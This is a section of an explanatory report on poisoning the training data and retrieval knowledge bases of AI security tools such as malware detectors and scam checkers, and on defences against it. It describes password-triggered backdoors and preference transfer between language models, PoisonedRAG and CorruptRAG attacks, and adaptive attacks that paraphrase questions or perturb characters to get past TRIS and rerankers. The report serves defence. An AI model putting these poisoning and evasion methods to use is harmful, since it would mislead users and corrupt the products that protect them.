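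Other experiments suggest that ordinary text can carry traits further than numbers can. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of traits passed down through successive models, cites work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a trait moved between models of different designs. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found the same with a more realistic dataset. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to give short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it.

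Student models from other model families still acquired the preference, to very different degrees. After training on the Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers, Llama 3.1 8B in 74% and Gemma 4 12B in only 6%. The same models never named him after training on clean data. None of the 11 data-cleaning methods the researchers tried reliably stopped the transfer, even when another model reworded every answer. The researchers could also create a backdoor by tying the preference to a password.

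Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, this effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 had about as strong an effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Adding clean data therefore weakens the effect, and a vendor that gets all its training answers from one outside model is the most exposed. The experiments tested preferences, not security verdicts, so they don't show whether a scam checker could learn to trust a particular sender this way.

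Backdoors can spread more directly through pictures. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a compromised image generator whose pictures contain hidden triggers. A user who trains another model on those pictures gives it the backdoor without handling the attacker's own data. A company that trained a face check on generated faces could be exposed in this way. According to *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), most of the evidence comes from diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise, and it is unclear whether backdoors spread the same way from newer flow-based generators.

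## What can a vendor do to keep bad data out?

A vendor can check that data hasn't changed since its publisher released it, wait before using it, restrict who may contribute, and prefer sources that other documents support. These measures stop some attacks with little effort, but none can show that a new claim is true. A small vendor that rents its language model can apply them only to data it collects itself and must rely on its supplier for the rest.

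### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of a picture produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. Carlini and colleagues recommend a standard function for computing it, called SHA-256. The maintainer of a picture collection computes each picture's hash when collecting it and publishes the hash beside the picture's web address. Anyone who later downloads the picture computes the hash again and discards the picture if the two hashes differ.

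This stops an attacker who buys an expired web address and swaps the picture, but only if the hash covers the picture and somebody checks it. One set of hashes for LAION-5B, a collection of five billion pictures, covered only the text of the addresses and captions, so a swapped picture would have passed. Two of the face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, did supply hashes of the pictures. Carlini and colleagues found that five of the six most popular download programs for each dataset ignored them. The sixth FaceScrub program checked the hashes automatically, while users of the sixth PubFig program had to run a separate script.

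Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million pictures in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A hash check can't distinguish a picture that a website has resized from one that an attacker has replaced, so a vendor that enforced it would have kept only a third of the collection. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of the good pictures, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

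A matching hash shows only that data hasn't changed since the hash was computed, so it can't reveal data that was already false. Suppose an outsider edits a community page on Monday to say that a courier collects fees by text, and a data supplier copies the page and computes its hash on Tuesday. Every later check of that copy will succeed, even though the page is false. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in seven other countries, includes the same warning about hashes and signatures. The Android apps that Lan and colleagues altered to attract false labels would also pass a hash check, because nobody changed them after the upload.

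A matching hash shows that a downloaded model is the file the publisher released, but it would also match if the publisher had planted a backdoor. NCSC-NZ describes a stronger check called a reproducible build. The developer releases the model's components and build instructions, and the user assembles the model and compares the result with the published hash. The user can then examine the components separately. Few small vendors could afford this for a large language model if it meant repeating the training.

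### Signatures and provenance

An attacker who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash next to it too. A digital signature makes such a swap harder to hide. The publisher signs the data with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that the data hasn't changed since.

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends signing the original data and having each person who changes it sign the new version. It also recommends recording the data's provenance in an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones. Before each training run, software should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the vendor should stop the training and audit the whole database.

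For a malware detector, such a record would show which threat feed supplied each file, when it arrived, and who changed its label. If the vendor learned in June that a feed had been compromised in May, it could find the affected files and every version of the detector trained on them. Without the record, it might have to discard everything the feed had ever supplied. If changes were signed, an insider like the one in Bowers and colleagues' experiment could also no longer relabel 32 examples anonymously.

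Provenance doesn't help when the history of a bad sample is accurate. In Nelson and colleagues' attack on a spam filter, a spammer really sent the messages and the owner correctly filed them as spam. An insider with a valid key, or someone who steals one, can also sign false data.

The main drawback is that every program that crops a picture or corrects a label has to record the change. NSA acknowledges that vendors may also need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with a ledger that nobody can edit. This matters most for identity checks, since customers may have a right to have their face records deleted.

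A dishonest or hacked dataset maintainer could give one customer a different list from the one everyone else gets. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of each dataset's contents, which would let customers notice this. They take the idea from the logs that browsers use to check websites' security certificates.

### Waiting before use

Delays give moderators time to remove bad entries before anyone copies them. Carlini and colleagues worked out two versions of this defense for Wikipedia, where an attacker can predict when a snapshot will copy an article and edit it minutes before.

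Wikipedia could copy its articles in a random order, so the attacker would not know when to make the edit. If moderators take Δ hours on average to undo a bad edit and the snapshot takes T hours, the share of articles protected is roughly

1 − Δ / T.

With an average of 2.5 hours and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, that comes to about 90%. The estimate assumes the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit each time a moderator removes it.

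Wikipedia could also wait before releasing each copied article and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. It would have to ignore changes by anyone else, or an attacker could use the wait to delete true material. Volunteers undo about 90% of malicious edits within a day, so about a tenth would survive a one-day hold, compared with half with a five-minute hold.

Both versions depend on somebody noticing the edit, so they work less well for articles that few people read, for languages with few moderators, and for changes that look correct to a human reader. A vendor's private database may have no moderators, in which case waiting achieves little.

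Security products also need fresh data. The NSA gives new malware as an example of a change that makes a trained model less accurate, and advises developers to update their models regularly. How much a delay matters depends on what the vendor uses the data for. Holding new samples for another day makes little difference to a detector that the vendor retrains every month. But if a fake shop opens on Monday morning and takes most of its victims' money by midnight, a list of scam websites with a one-day delay will warn almost nobody in time.

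A reasonable compromise is to delay approvals but not warnings. The vendor could act on a report of a fraudulent website at once, marking the warning as provisional, but review any report that a website is safe, or any request to remove a warning, before acting on it. Customers can lose money if a fraudulent website is approved, while a false warning often only delays a purchase.

But attackers can use quick warnings to block legitimate businesses, as the false alarms that spread between antivirus companies showed. The vendor would therefore need a person to confirm any warning about a well-known program or website before it takes effect. This check would protect small businesses less than large ones.

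### Deciding what to admit

**Approved sources.** The NSA advises organisations to use only authoritative sources as far as possible. An approved list would have excluded the BBC journalist's invented ranking of hot-dog eaters, which appeared on a little-known personal website. It would not necessarily have excluded the scam phone numbers that Aurascape found, since some of these were on hacked university and government sites. Approving particular pages or signed feeds is safer than approving a whole domain, but it takes more work. The larger drawback is that any approved list would miss the informal places where early news of a vulnerability or scam often appears.

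NSA suggests accepting a claim from unchecked pages crawled from the open web only if many different websites make it. For example, a developer might use a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, unless others copied the claim from the first poisoned site. The rule would also hold back a genuine warning that only one organisation had published so far.

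**Limits per contributor.** A vendor can cap the number of training samples or reports it accepts from one person. In Bowers and colleagues' experiment, 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor. If the same number worked against a scam checker that learns from users' reports, an attacker would need seven accounts under a limit of five reports per account, and 32 under a limit of one. Even 32 is not many for spammers like those who attacked Gmail with large numbers of accounts.

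The limit therefore offers little protection if accounts are easy to open. It works better when applied to something harder to duplicate, such as a paid subscription or a verified business. Some honest contributors also need to exceed the limit. A national fraud agency, for example, might send thousands of reports a day, but exempting it would make its account more valuable to steal.

**Human review.** People can't check every new record, but they can check those that would change an existing verdict, which is a far better use of their time than random spot checks. If 20,000 reports arrive in a day and 1% would switch a verdict between "dangerous" and "safe", reviewers have 200 to check.

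Reviewing records that change a verdict works best for lists and knowledge bases, where one record can decide an answer. A new website has no earlier verdict, so the vendor should also review the first record that calls an unknown site safe. Backdoors are harder to catch this way. In Severi and colleagues' attack, every poisoned file was a harmless program with a correct "harmless" label, and no single file would have stood out as changing a verdict. Reviewers also need time to compare a report with other evidence, because machine-written threat reports can look genuine.

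**Quarantine.** NCSC-NZ recommends storing outside data on an isolated system and scanning it there before moving it to internal systems. This protects well against files that contain ordinary malicious code, but less dependably against poisoned training samples, which may pass the scan. The outlier filter that Utomo and colleagues tested caught only about 10% of the poisoned files in their stealthiest attack.

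A vendor can **keep user uploads separate** from the knowledge base that all customers share. The assistant needs to read a suspicious letter to answer the customer who uploaded it, but it doesn't need to add the letter to the shared knowledge base. This separation prevents one person's planted document from affecting other customers. It doesn't protect a customer whom a scammer has persuaded to upload a forged "safety certificate" for a fake shop.

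Separation also means the vendor learns less from customers who encounter a new scam first. The vendor can recover some of this information by having its reviewers investigate uploads, with the customers' permission. NSA advises developers to hold user feedback that will change the model to the same security standards as training data.

### Ranking sources with AuthRank

Some planted documents will get past these rules, so a lookup tool can also rank the documents it admits. *AuthRank* adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Jia and colleagues reasoned that an attacker can easily imitate the style of a threat report but will find it harder to get other documents to support the fake report.

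Threat reports rarely cite each other, so AuthRank uses a language model to create citations between them. The model compares pairs of documents on similar subjects and rates, from 0 to 1, how far the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one. AuthRank treats the later document as citing the earlier one and weights the citation by the rating. A later report that contradicts an earlier one will usually get a low rating and add little support to it.

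The basic score of document i is

α(i) = (1 − β) / n + β × Σ [w(j, i) / W(j)] × α(j).

Here n is the number of documents, and β is 0.85. The sum covers every document j that cites i. The weight of that citation is w(j, i), and W(j) is the total weight of all the citations that j makes. Every document starts with the same small amount and passes on 85% of its score to the documents it cites, in proportion to the weights of those citations.

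In this simplified example, document A is a notice from a courier that it never requests fees by text. Document B is a consumer agency's later warning, which builds on the notice. Document C is a planted page saying the courier does collect fees by text, and no other document builds on it. The starting amount is 0.15 / 3 = 0.05.

| Document | Cited by | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: courier's notice | B | 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 | 0.0925 |
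| B: agency's warning | None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C: planted page | None | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A ranks above C, the planted page, even if C's wording is closer to the customer's question. But B, which is genuine, scores no higher than C because nobody has yet written anything that builds on it.

To help new reports, AuthRank gradually lowers the scores of documents older than a chosen age and adds the average score of the author's earlier documents. It then rescales the results to between 0 and 1. If the tool normally retrieves k passages, it now retrieves the 2k passages most similar to the question and keeps the k with the highest AuthRank scores. Selecting by similarity first prevents a well-supported document on another subject from displacing a relevant one. The language model also receives the scores, with instructions to take them into account.

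Jia and colleagues tested the method on MS MARCO, a public question set, with one to five poisoned documents per question. The method raised the share of correct answers by about 10 to 15 percentage points in most cases. The dataset had no dates or authors, so this gain came from the citations alone.

Their threat-intelligence tests were much smaller, with about 300 excerpts and five questions. For the four questions the assistant answered correctly, the best genuine source scored between 0.85 and 0.94, and no planted document scored above 0.33. The assistant gave no answer to the remaining question, for which the software had retrieved only planted documents.

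In another test, the attacker published a blog post declaring a web domain harmless, planning to use it later to spread malware. The assistant repeated the claim without AuthRank, but with AuthRank it said it didn't know, because the post scored only 0.05. That answer would at least give an analyst a reason to investigate.

These results assume the attacker doesn't know about the ranking. Suppose the attacker in the parcel example publishes two more pages that build only on C, the planted page. With five documents, the starting amount is 0.03. A scores 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.0555, while C scores 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.06 = 0.081 and ranks first. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this kind of attack and add that someone could also impersonate a respected author. They suggest starting from a small group of verified authors or requiring several authors to agree, but haven't tested either idea.

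The property that suppresses planted pages also suppresses genuine first reports from unknown researchers, which may be the most valuable documents in threat intelligence. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The initial computation of the links took up to a few hours, so a small vendor could probably run the method. The method seems better suited to making an assistant more cautious than to deciding on its own which new reports to believe.

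### What governments recommend

The 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners lists ten general practices. The first three concern reliable sources and provenance, hashes, and digital signatures. The others are trusted computing systems, access controls, encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. Most of these protect data an organisation already holds, and encryption protects false records as well as true ones. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote the guidance, addresses it to defence companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure in its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), but consumer vendors can follow it too.

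The NSA suggests adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned samples if there are few of them. This may reduce general damage to a model, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a vendor shouldn't count on it to prevent a backdoor.

A revised version of the New Zealand publication came out in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) summarises the changes, which include adding quarantine for outside data and performance tests for models. The guidance also states that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it names no incident, so readers can't judge how serious the cases were.

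In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a recommended format for an AI "bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI system. The list should name each model's producer, the earlier models it was built from, and a hash of the model file. It should also describe how data moves through the system, including to outside services such as web search, and be signed by whoever compiled it. Dataset entries cover where the data came from (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*).

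Such a list is mainly useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular checkpoint, a vendor with an accurate list can quickly find out whether its product descends from that checkpoint. But the list doesn't show that any ingredient is clean. The format is also voluntary, and a supplier may not know or disclose everything that belongs on the list.

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out that the G7 format supplements rather than replaces the ordinary list of software components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the recommendations for the ordinary list in July. The new version recommends a hash of each component and a signature from the list's author, so both lists now support the same basic checks.

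### A small vendor and its suppliers

A small company that sells a scam checker often rents its language model over the internet. The company never receives the model file, so it can't compute the file's hash or inspect the model's training data. It may also buy threat feeds and a face-comparison service from other companies.

| Part of the product | What the vendor can do | What it must trust a supplier for |
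|---|---|---|
| Rented language model | Keep to one version where possible, and test each new version before switching | Pretraining data, human ratings, and any earlier models it was built from |
| Fine-tuning examples | Record their origin, limit contributors and review labels | Secure handling of the examples and of the resulting model |
| Knowledge base | Approve sources, delay approvals, rank documents and keep user uploads separate | The accuracy of the original publications |
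| Built-in web search | Restrict it to approved sites, if the service allows this | The choice and ranking of pages |
| Threat feed | Check signatures and record which feed supplied each entry | Checking reports and withdrawing false ones |
| Face-comparison service | Control how customers take their enrolment photos | Training data for the face model and the liveness test |

NSA advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data to avoid it for now. A vendor that rents a general language model can hardly follow this advice, since the supplier has probably trained the model on such data already. NSA therefore also tells customers to seek assurances about the training data, and to consider requiring a formal certificate that it contained no known compromised data. This certificate has limited value, because a supplier that never looked for poison could truthfully sign that it knew of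 none. A description of how the supplier filters its data, with test results, would be more useful. NSA also recommends asking for this, but says it can't yet prescribe exact filtering methods.

A vendor's contract with its AI supplier can cover some of what the vendor can't inspect. NCSC-NZ recommends contracts that require suppliers to report incidents, restrict their use of the customer's data, secure a right to audit them, and state who is responsible for what. A small vendor may not be able to negotiate any of these terms with a large AI company. It can still choose between suppliers based on what they publish, and it can avoid letting the rented model alone make decisions such as whether an unknown website is safe.

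## How much protection remains once bad data is inside?

A vendor can still limit the damage after poisoned data gets past its checks. It can train many models and combine their votes, repair a finished model, or screen the documents an assistant retrieves. Voting can come with a mathematical guarantee, but only up to a certain number of poisoned items. The other methods stop many known attacks but are much less effective against attackers who have studied them.

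### Splitting the training data among many models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence that limits the influence of any single training sample. A program computes a number from each sample's content and uses it to put the sample into one of, say, 1,000 groups. The vendor trains a separate model on each group. When a new file arrives, all 1,000 models classify it, and the system uses the most common answer.

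An inserted sample goes into only one group, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 620 models call a file malicious and 380 call it harmless. Each poisoned sample can at most move one vote from "malicious" to "harmless", which narrows the gap by two. After 119 insertions, the count is at worst 501 to 499, and the verdict stands. One more could produce a tie. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the verdict survives any number of insertions or deletions up to

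(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2,

rounded down. Altering or relabelling an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned samples contain, and it also applies when a vendor has already trained on them. If there were no more than 119 bad samples, a 620-to-380 verdict would have been the same without them. The guarantee requires each sample's group to depend only on that sample's content, because otherwise adding one sample could move others into different groups. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so that the same data always produces the same model.

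Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the method also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of images. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions guaranteed to leave the answer correct for at least half of the test images.

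| Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photos of ten kinds of object | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photos of ten kinds of object | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

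The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models, so a strong one needs many models. But each additional model leaves less data for the others. With 3,000 models, each learned from about 20 images of digits and was right only half the time, though their combined vote was right 93% of the time. For photos of objects, which are harder to learn, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 weakened the guarantee because poorly trained models agree less often.

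Tian and colleagues' backdoor needed 30 files, so a guarantee against nine or 20 insertions would not have covered it. Malware collections are much larger than these image sets and could support more models, but Levine and Feizi did not test malware.

The guarantee is stronger if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn from the whole collection without its labels, and each uses only its own group's labels. On the photos of objects, 1,000 models reached 89% accuracy, and at least half of the test images were guaranteed to be classified correctly despite 392 false labels. This version would suit a vendor worried about an insider who relabels samples. It would not cover the label spoofing that Lan and colleagues tested, because that attacker also supplies the files.

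Counting votes assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned sample completely controls the model it reaches. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to measure the most harm that false labels could do. Wang and Feizi mention another variant, which trains each model on data from a different period. It protects against attacks that start too late or end too soon to reach enough of the models. This might suit malware detectors, because their samples come with dates.

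### Why large language models don't use this method

Training many models need not take longer than training one, because each model has less to learn and can be smaller. Wang and Feizi trained 16 reduced models on 1.28 million images in a total of 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. But every model has to process every new input, so the 16 models took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 images, while the single model took 14. Even when all 16 models agree, they can guarantee a classification against only seven insertions.

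The numbers are far worse for a large language model. To guarantee that the 250 documents Souly and colleagues planted could not change an answer, a developer would need at least 501 models, all agreeing. Each model would learn from only about one five-hundredth of the text, making it much less capable, and all 501 would have to run for every word of the answer.

Voting is more plausible for fine-tuning, which uses less data and starts each copy from a capable model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a test in which 20 copies of OLMo-1B, a small language model, voted on each token of the answer. The attacker had manipulated 10% of the human preference examples used in training. When the attack targeted Donald Trump, its success rate fell from 35.7% against a single model to 1.5% against the group.

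This result comes from experiments, and the formal guarantee for 20 models covers only nine insertions. If the supplier's original model already contained a backdoor, all 20 copies could inherit it and vote for the attacker's answer.

### Repairing a trained malware detector

A company that buys a finished detector can't split up the training data, but it may be able to alter the model. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a repair for neural networks that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The user needs full access to the model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled files.

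The repair relies on a difference inside the network. When a poisoned detector processes malware with the trigger, some of its neurons behave differently from the way they behave on other malware. PBP tries to find and weaken these neurons in two stages:

1. It trains a new network on the clean files, while pushing the average activity of each layer, and the spread of that activity, towards the values in the suspect network. It marks the parameters under the most pressure to change as probable parts of the backdoor.
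2. It adds a little random noise to the suspect network and fine-tunes it on the clean files. In every other round, it reverses the updates to the marked parameters, so that the network unlearns what they do. The ordinary rounds in between preserve its accuracy on normal files.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Severi and colleagues' attack on Windows files from EMBER, and on an Android backdoor that protects one family of malware. The table shows how often marked malware escaped detection.

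| Files and poisoned share | Before repair | After ordinary fine-tuning | After PBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 17.8% |
| Windows, 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 17.6% |
| Android, 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% |
| Android, 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| Android, 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did almost nothing, even though it used only clean files. Other repair methods were unreliable. One cut the Android attack's success rate to 0.01% when 2% of the data was poisoned, but left it at 98.8% when 1% was.

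PBP did much better, but the paper's summary overstates the result by describing a fall to almost zero. On Windows files, about one in six pieces of marked malware still escaped detection, which is enough for a criminal who can send many. Accuracy on ordinary Windows files also fell from about 99% to 96.5%, so the detector made about 35 mistakes per 1,000 files instead of ten. A vendor might accept this for a few days while it trains a replacement, but probably not permanently.

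The files PBP uses for the repair must also be free of poison. If the vendor takes them from the threat feed that supplied the poison, the repair may train the backdoor back into the network. PBP can't repair detectors built from decision trees, because they have no neurons to adjust.

### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, applies voting to retrieved documents. The language model answers the question from each document alone. Software then keeps the keywords that enough of these answers share, and the model writes the final answer from them.

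With this method, a planted document can affect only the answer drawn from it. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, note that the method guarantees protection against a limited number of corrupted documents. The limit applies to the documents retrieved for the question, not to the whole knowledge base. The guarantee also requires the genuine documents to agree strongly enough to outvote the planted ones.

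Suppose an assistant retrieves ten documents about a courier's fees. Eight say that the courier never requests fees by text, and the other two are planted. If documents vote on which keywords the assistant can use in its answer, and a keyword needs support from five of them, the two planted pages can't overturn the correct answer. But voting favours the scammer when a scam is so new that planted pages outnumber genuine warnings.

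Reading documents separately also stops the model from combining facts from different documents. This should hinder attacks like InceptionRAG, which splits a false claim between two passages, but it also makes it harder to answer ordinary questions that need two documents. In Munir and colleagues' tests, the method needed 31 to 36 calls to a language model per question, compared with one for an ordinary lookup.

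### Filtering the retrieved documents

Other defences try to remove planted documents before the model writes its answer. TRIS, Munir and colleagues' own design, has three checks:

- **Clustering.** A separate model converts the retrieved documents into vectors, and software sorts them into three groups of similar texts. It keeps the largest group.
- **Overlap.** Software compares the question with roughly the first 20 words of each document and discards documents that nearly repeat it. This catches planted texts that copy the question to improve their similarity score.
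- **Consistency.** A language model answers the question without any documents, then compares each document's claim with that answer. It discards a document that clearly contradicts the answer, unless there is evidence of a real change. If the model isn't sure, it keeps the document.

The consistency check is slow, so by default TRIS uses it only when the other two checks disagree. The tests used the PoisonedRAG attack, with 50 retrieved documents per question and 100 questions from each set.

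| Question set | Attack success without TRIS | Attack success with TRIS | Correct answers without TRIS | Correct answers with TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 13% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 32% | 76% |

Most of the protection came from the overlap check. On the Natural Questions dataset, that check alone reduced the attack's success rate to 4%, while clustering alone left it at 33%. Clustering also needs enough documents to work. When the system retrieved only five, the number many systems in earlier experiments used, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

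*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) examines the language model's internal activity instead of the documents. It records this activity in every layer just before the model starts its answer. A small neural network then compares the recording with labelled examples from correct and poisoned answers, and gives the recording the label of the closest example.

Across five language models and three question sets, RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers. It wrongly flagged about 1% of correct answers in many tests, but up to 7.5% in some. The check takes about two thousandths of a second.

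As with morph detectors, if attacks are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. A vendor could use an alarm to trigger a slower check, but blocking every flagged answer would annoy customers.

RevPRAG needs access to the model's internal activity, so a small vendor that rents its model can't run the detector. Tan and colleagues suggest that the companies supplying the models could run it. They also acknowledge that publishing their code may lead to attacks designed to avoid the detector, but they don't report testing such an attack.

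### Comparing defences on the same attacks

Designers of a defence choose their own test conditions, so comparisons by other researchers are more informative. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences. The table shows results for two of the attacks on the Natural Questions dataset, where GPT-4o mini answered each question using five retrieved texts.

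| Defence | PoisonedRAG success | CorruptRAG success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 89% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 96% |
| Removing unusually unpredictable text | 60% | 90% |
| Removing texts with abnormally long vectors | 61% | 90% |
| InstructRAG (the model explains which texts help) | 57% | 53% |
| AstuteRAG (the model also uses its own knowledge) | 58% | 59% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 25% |
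| TrustRAG (filtering plus checks by the model) | 5% | 3% |

The two simple filters failed because a language model can write false passages that look as ordinary as genuine ones. RobustRAG cut the attacks' success by half or more, but the system answered only 43% of the questions correctly under both attacks. With TrustRAG, it answered about 70% correctly. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG did much better against attacks meant to make the assistant refuse to answer. In one such attack, each reduced the refusal rate from 87% to 1% or less.

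Changing the language model made less difference than using TrustRAG. Across ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 54% to 76% of questions.

Adding correct documents to the knowledge base helped more than most of the defences. Zhang, Xin and colleagues made a medium and a large expansion of each collection by adding texts that gave the right answer. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with the medium expansion and 3% with the large one. A stronger version of CorruptRAG still succeeded 50% of the time with the medium expansion and 20% with the large one.

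A vendor can easily copy this for predictable questions, such as by storing several genuine pages about each large bank's login address. The pages should come from independent sources, or one error could appear in all of them. There may be no correct pages to add about a scam that began this morning.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Many retrieval systems already include a reranker, a model that reads the question and each candidate document together and picks the most relevant documents. This is a more careful comparison than the initial search, which scores each text's vector separately. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* that a reranker is also a useful defence against poisoned data. They retrieved 100 candidates per question, had a reranker choose five, and used an 8-billion-parameter language model.

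The reranker was trained only on clean documents, but it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 72.6% to 34.8%. The success rate of one version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. The researchers attached the question to every candidate document before reranking, so that poisoned documents would gain no advantage by copying it.

They then designed an attack for systems with a reranker. It uses focused, authoritative-sounding text, which rerankers rank highly, and changes about 1% of the characters to raise the text's rank. The table shows its success on Natural Questions.

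| Defence added to the reranker | PoisonedRAG | New attack | Time for 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 72.2% | 3.4 minutes |
| RobustRAG | 28.8% | 69.2% | 25.3 minutes |
| TrustRAG | 21.8% | 48.0% | 16.8 minutes |

The attacker has to know the reranker or have a similar one to carry out the full attack. Without the calculated character changes, the attack still succeeded 63% of the time when the reranker was the only defence. It succeeded 58.6% of the time with the changes but only one planted document.

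TrustRAG did far better in the 2025 benchmark, where it held every targeted attack to a success rate of 6% or less. The new attack explains only part of the difference, because PoisonedRAG also did better against TrustRAG here than in the benchmark. The two teams used different language models, questions and criteria for success. A vendor therefore can't assume a published success rate will apply to its own product.

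TRIS also weakened when the attacker knew how it worked. Munir and colleagues simulated an attacker who paraphrased the question instead of copying it. The planted texts were still nearly always among the 50 retrieved, but the overlap check caught almost none of them. Without any defence, this attack succeeded on 45% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset. The clustering and overlap checks reduced that to 32%. Adding the consistency check for every question reduced it to 15%, but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question.

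That level of protection may not extend to new threats. In a test with ten questions about recent events the model had no information about, the consistency check did not classify any document. It did no harm, and the other two checks removed all 30 planted texts. But if an attacker paraphrased a false report about a new scam, the overlap check would probably miss it and the consistency check would have nothing to compare it with. Only clustering would remain, and it keeps the largest group of documents, which could be the attacker's.

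Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who also know which model does the clustering or what thresholds TRIS uses. They withdrew any claim that TRIS beats TrustRAG against informed attackers after the two performed about equally on 30 questions.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When a customer reports a wrong answer, the vendor needs to find the document behind it. A log of the documents used for each answer narrows the search to a handful. *RAGForensics* then uses a language model to judge which of those documents support the reported answer, but this can begin only after somebody has doubted the answer.

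*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TRACE that checks for poisoning without needing prior suspicion. It calculates how strongly each word in the retrieved documents influences the model towards giving an answer. It ignores common words and words from the question, and looks for influential words or phrases that recur in several documents. It then repeats the calculation with each of these as the answer, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur across documents.

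The phrases TRACE finds often reveal what the attacker wanted the assistant to say. When set to catch as many attacks as possible, TRACE identified at least part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on two question sets and over 70% on HotpotQA. The vendor could then search the knowledge base for other documents that make the same claim.

In a direct comparison, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of the attacks and RAGForensics detected 85% to 99%. TRACE took one to nine seconds per question and was faster than RAGForensics for every model tested. But a more balanced setting detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions.

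TRACE can flag genuine agreement as an attack, because genuine documents also repeat the right answer. On 17 questions where at least three genuine documents supported the correct answer, it raised false alarms 39% of the time. It can also miss a single planted document, because there is no repetition to detect. Chen and colleagues recommend it as an initial screen before closer investigation, not as an automatic block.

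### Removing the effect

Once the vendor finds a planted document, it can delete the document, and the assistant will stop retrieving it. The vendor should also delete stored answers and memory entries based on the document, and use its log to find other customers who received the same false information.

Bad data cannot be removed from a trained model the way a document can be deleted. Each training update adjusts many parameters, and later updates build on the result, so a bad sample's effect is not confined to one part of the model. PBP is designed to locate that effect, but the Windows results show how much can remain.

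Rolling back to an earlier version is more dependable if the vendor knows when the poisoning began. Suppose a company releases a new malware detector every month and learns in August that one of its threat feeds has contained poisoned files since May. It can restore the April version the same day. That version has never processed the poisoned files, but it also hasn't learned from any malware discovered since. The company could cover part of the gap with lists of known malicious files while it trains a new detector.

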